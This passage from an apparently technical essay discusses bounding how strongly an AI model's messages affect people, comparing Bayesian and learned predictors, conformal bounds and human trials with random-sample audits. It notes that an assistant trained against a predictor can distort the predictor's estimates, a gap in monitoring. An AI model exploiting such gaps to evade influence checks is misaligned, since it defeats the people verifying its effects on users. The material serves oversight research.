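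The proof is this easy only if the likelihood ratios are given. A developer can measure them for a fixed list of messages. But for open-ended text, a language model would have to estimate them, so the verifier would again have to bound a transformer's output over all permitted messages.

The human-error bound is no easier to obtain for a Bayesian model than for a network, because it can't be derived from either Bayes' rule or the network's weights. Conformal prediction works the same way for both kinds of model and gives the less accurate one a wider interval. In the age-judgment experiment, Bayes' rule was off by 0.25 for people who were nearly certain. If the 950th residual were that large, adding an output bound of 0.06 would give a total of 0.31, which exceeds an ε of 0.20. A learned predictor with a looser output bound of 0.10 and a residual of 0.05 would total 0.15 and satisfy the specification.

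### Uses that need no proof

A predictor can be valuable without either bound, provided that people have the last word.

A learned predictor f can help find violations. Researchers can run f on a million messages, take the 100 with the largest predicted effects, and test those on volunteers where it is ethical to do so. If 30 of them break the limit, the developer has 30 confirmed violations, however unreliable f is in general. Testing 100 random messages might have found none. The search doesn't show that the other 999,900 messages are within the limit, since f may have underestimated the effects of some of them.

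Ranking systems also requires less accuracy from f than measuring their effects. If f predicts average effects of 0.04 and 0.09 for two versions of an assistant but underestimates both by 0.03, the true averages are 0.07 and 0.12, and the order is still right. The errors must be similar for both versions, which is doubtful once a developer has trained one of them against f. A small experiment with both versions can check the order before anyone relies on it.

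Finally, developers can use a predictor to choose which messages to test in a human trial. They might test any message with a predicted effect above 0.10, and any message on which five separately trained predictors differ by more than 0.05. They also test a random sample of the messages this filter lets through, to find out what it misses. If a sample of 300 contains no violations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the messages the filter lets through are violations. This holds if the experiments are large enough to recognize a violation and the assistant keeps sending the same kinds of messages, even if the predictor is opaque, biased or badly calibrated. A better predictor lets fewer violations through, but the 1% bound comes entirely from people's responses to the random sample.
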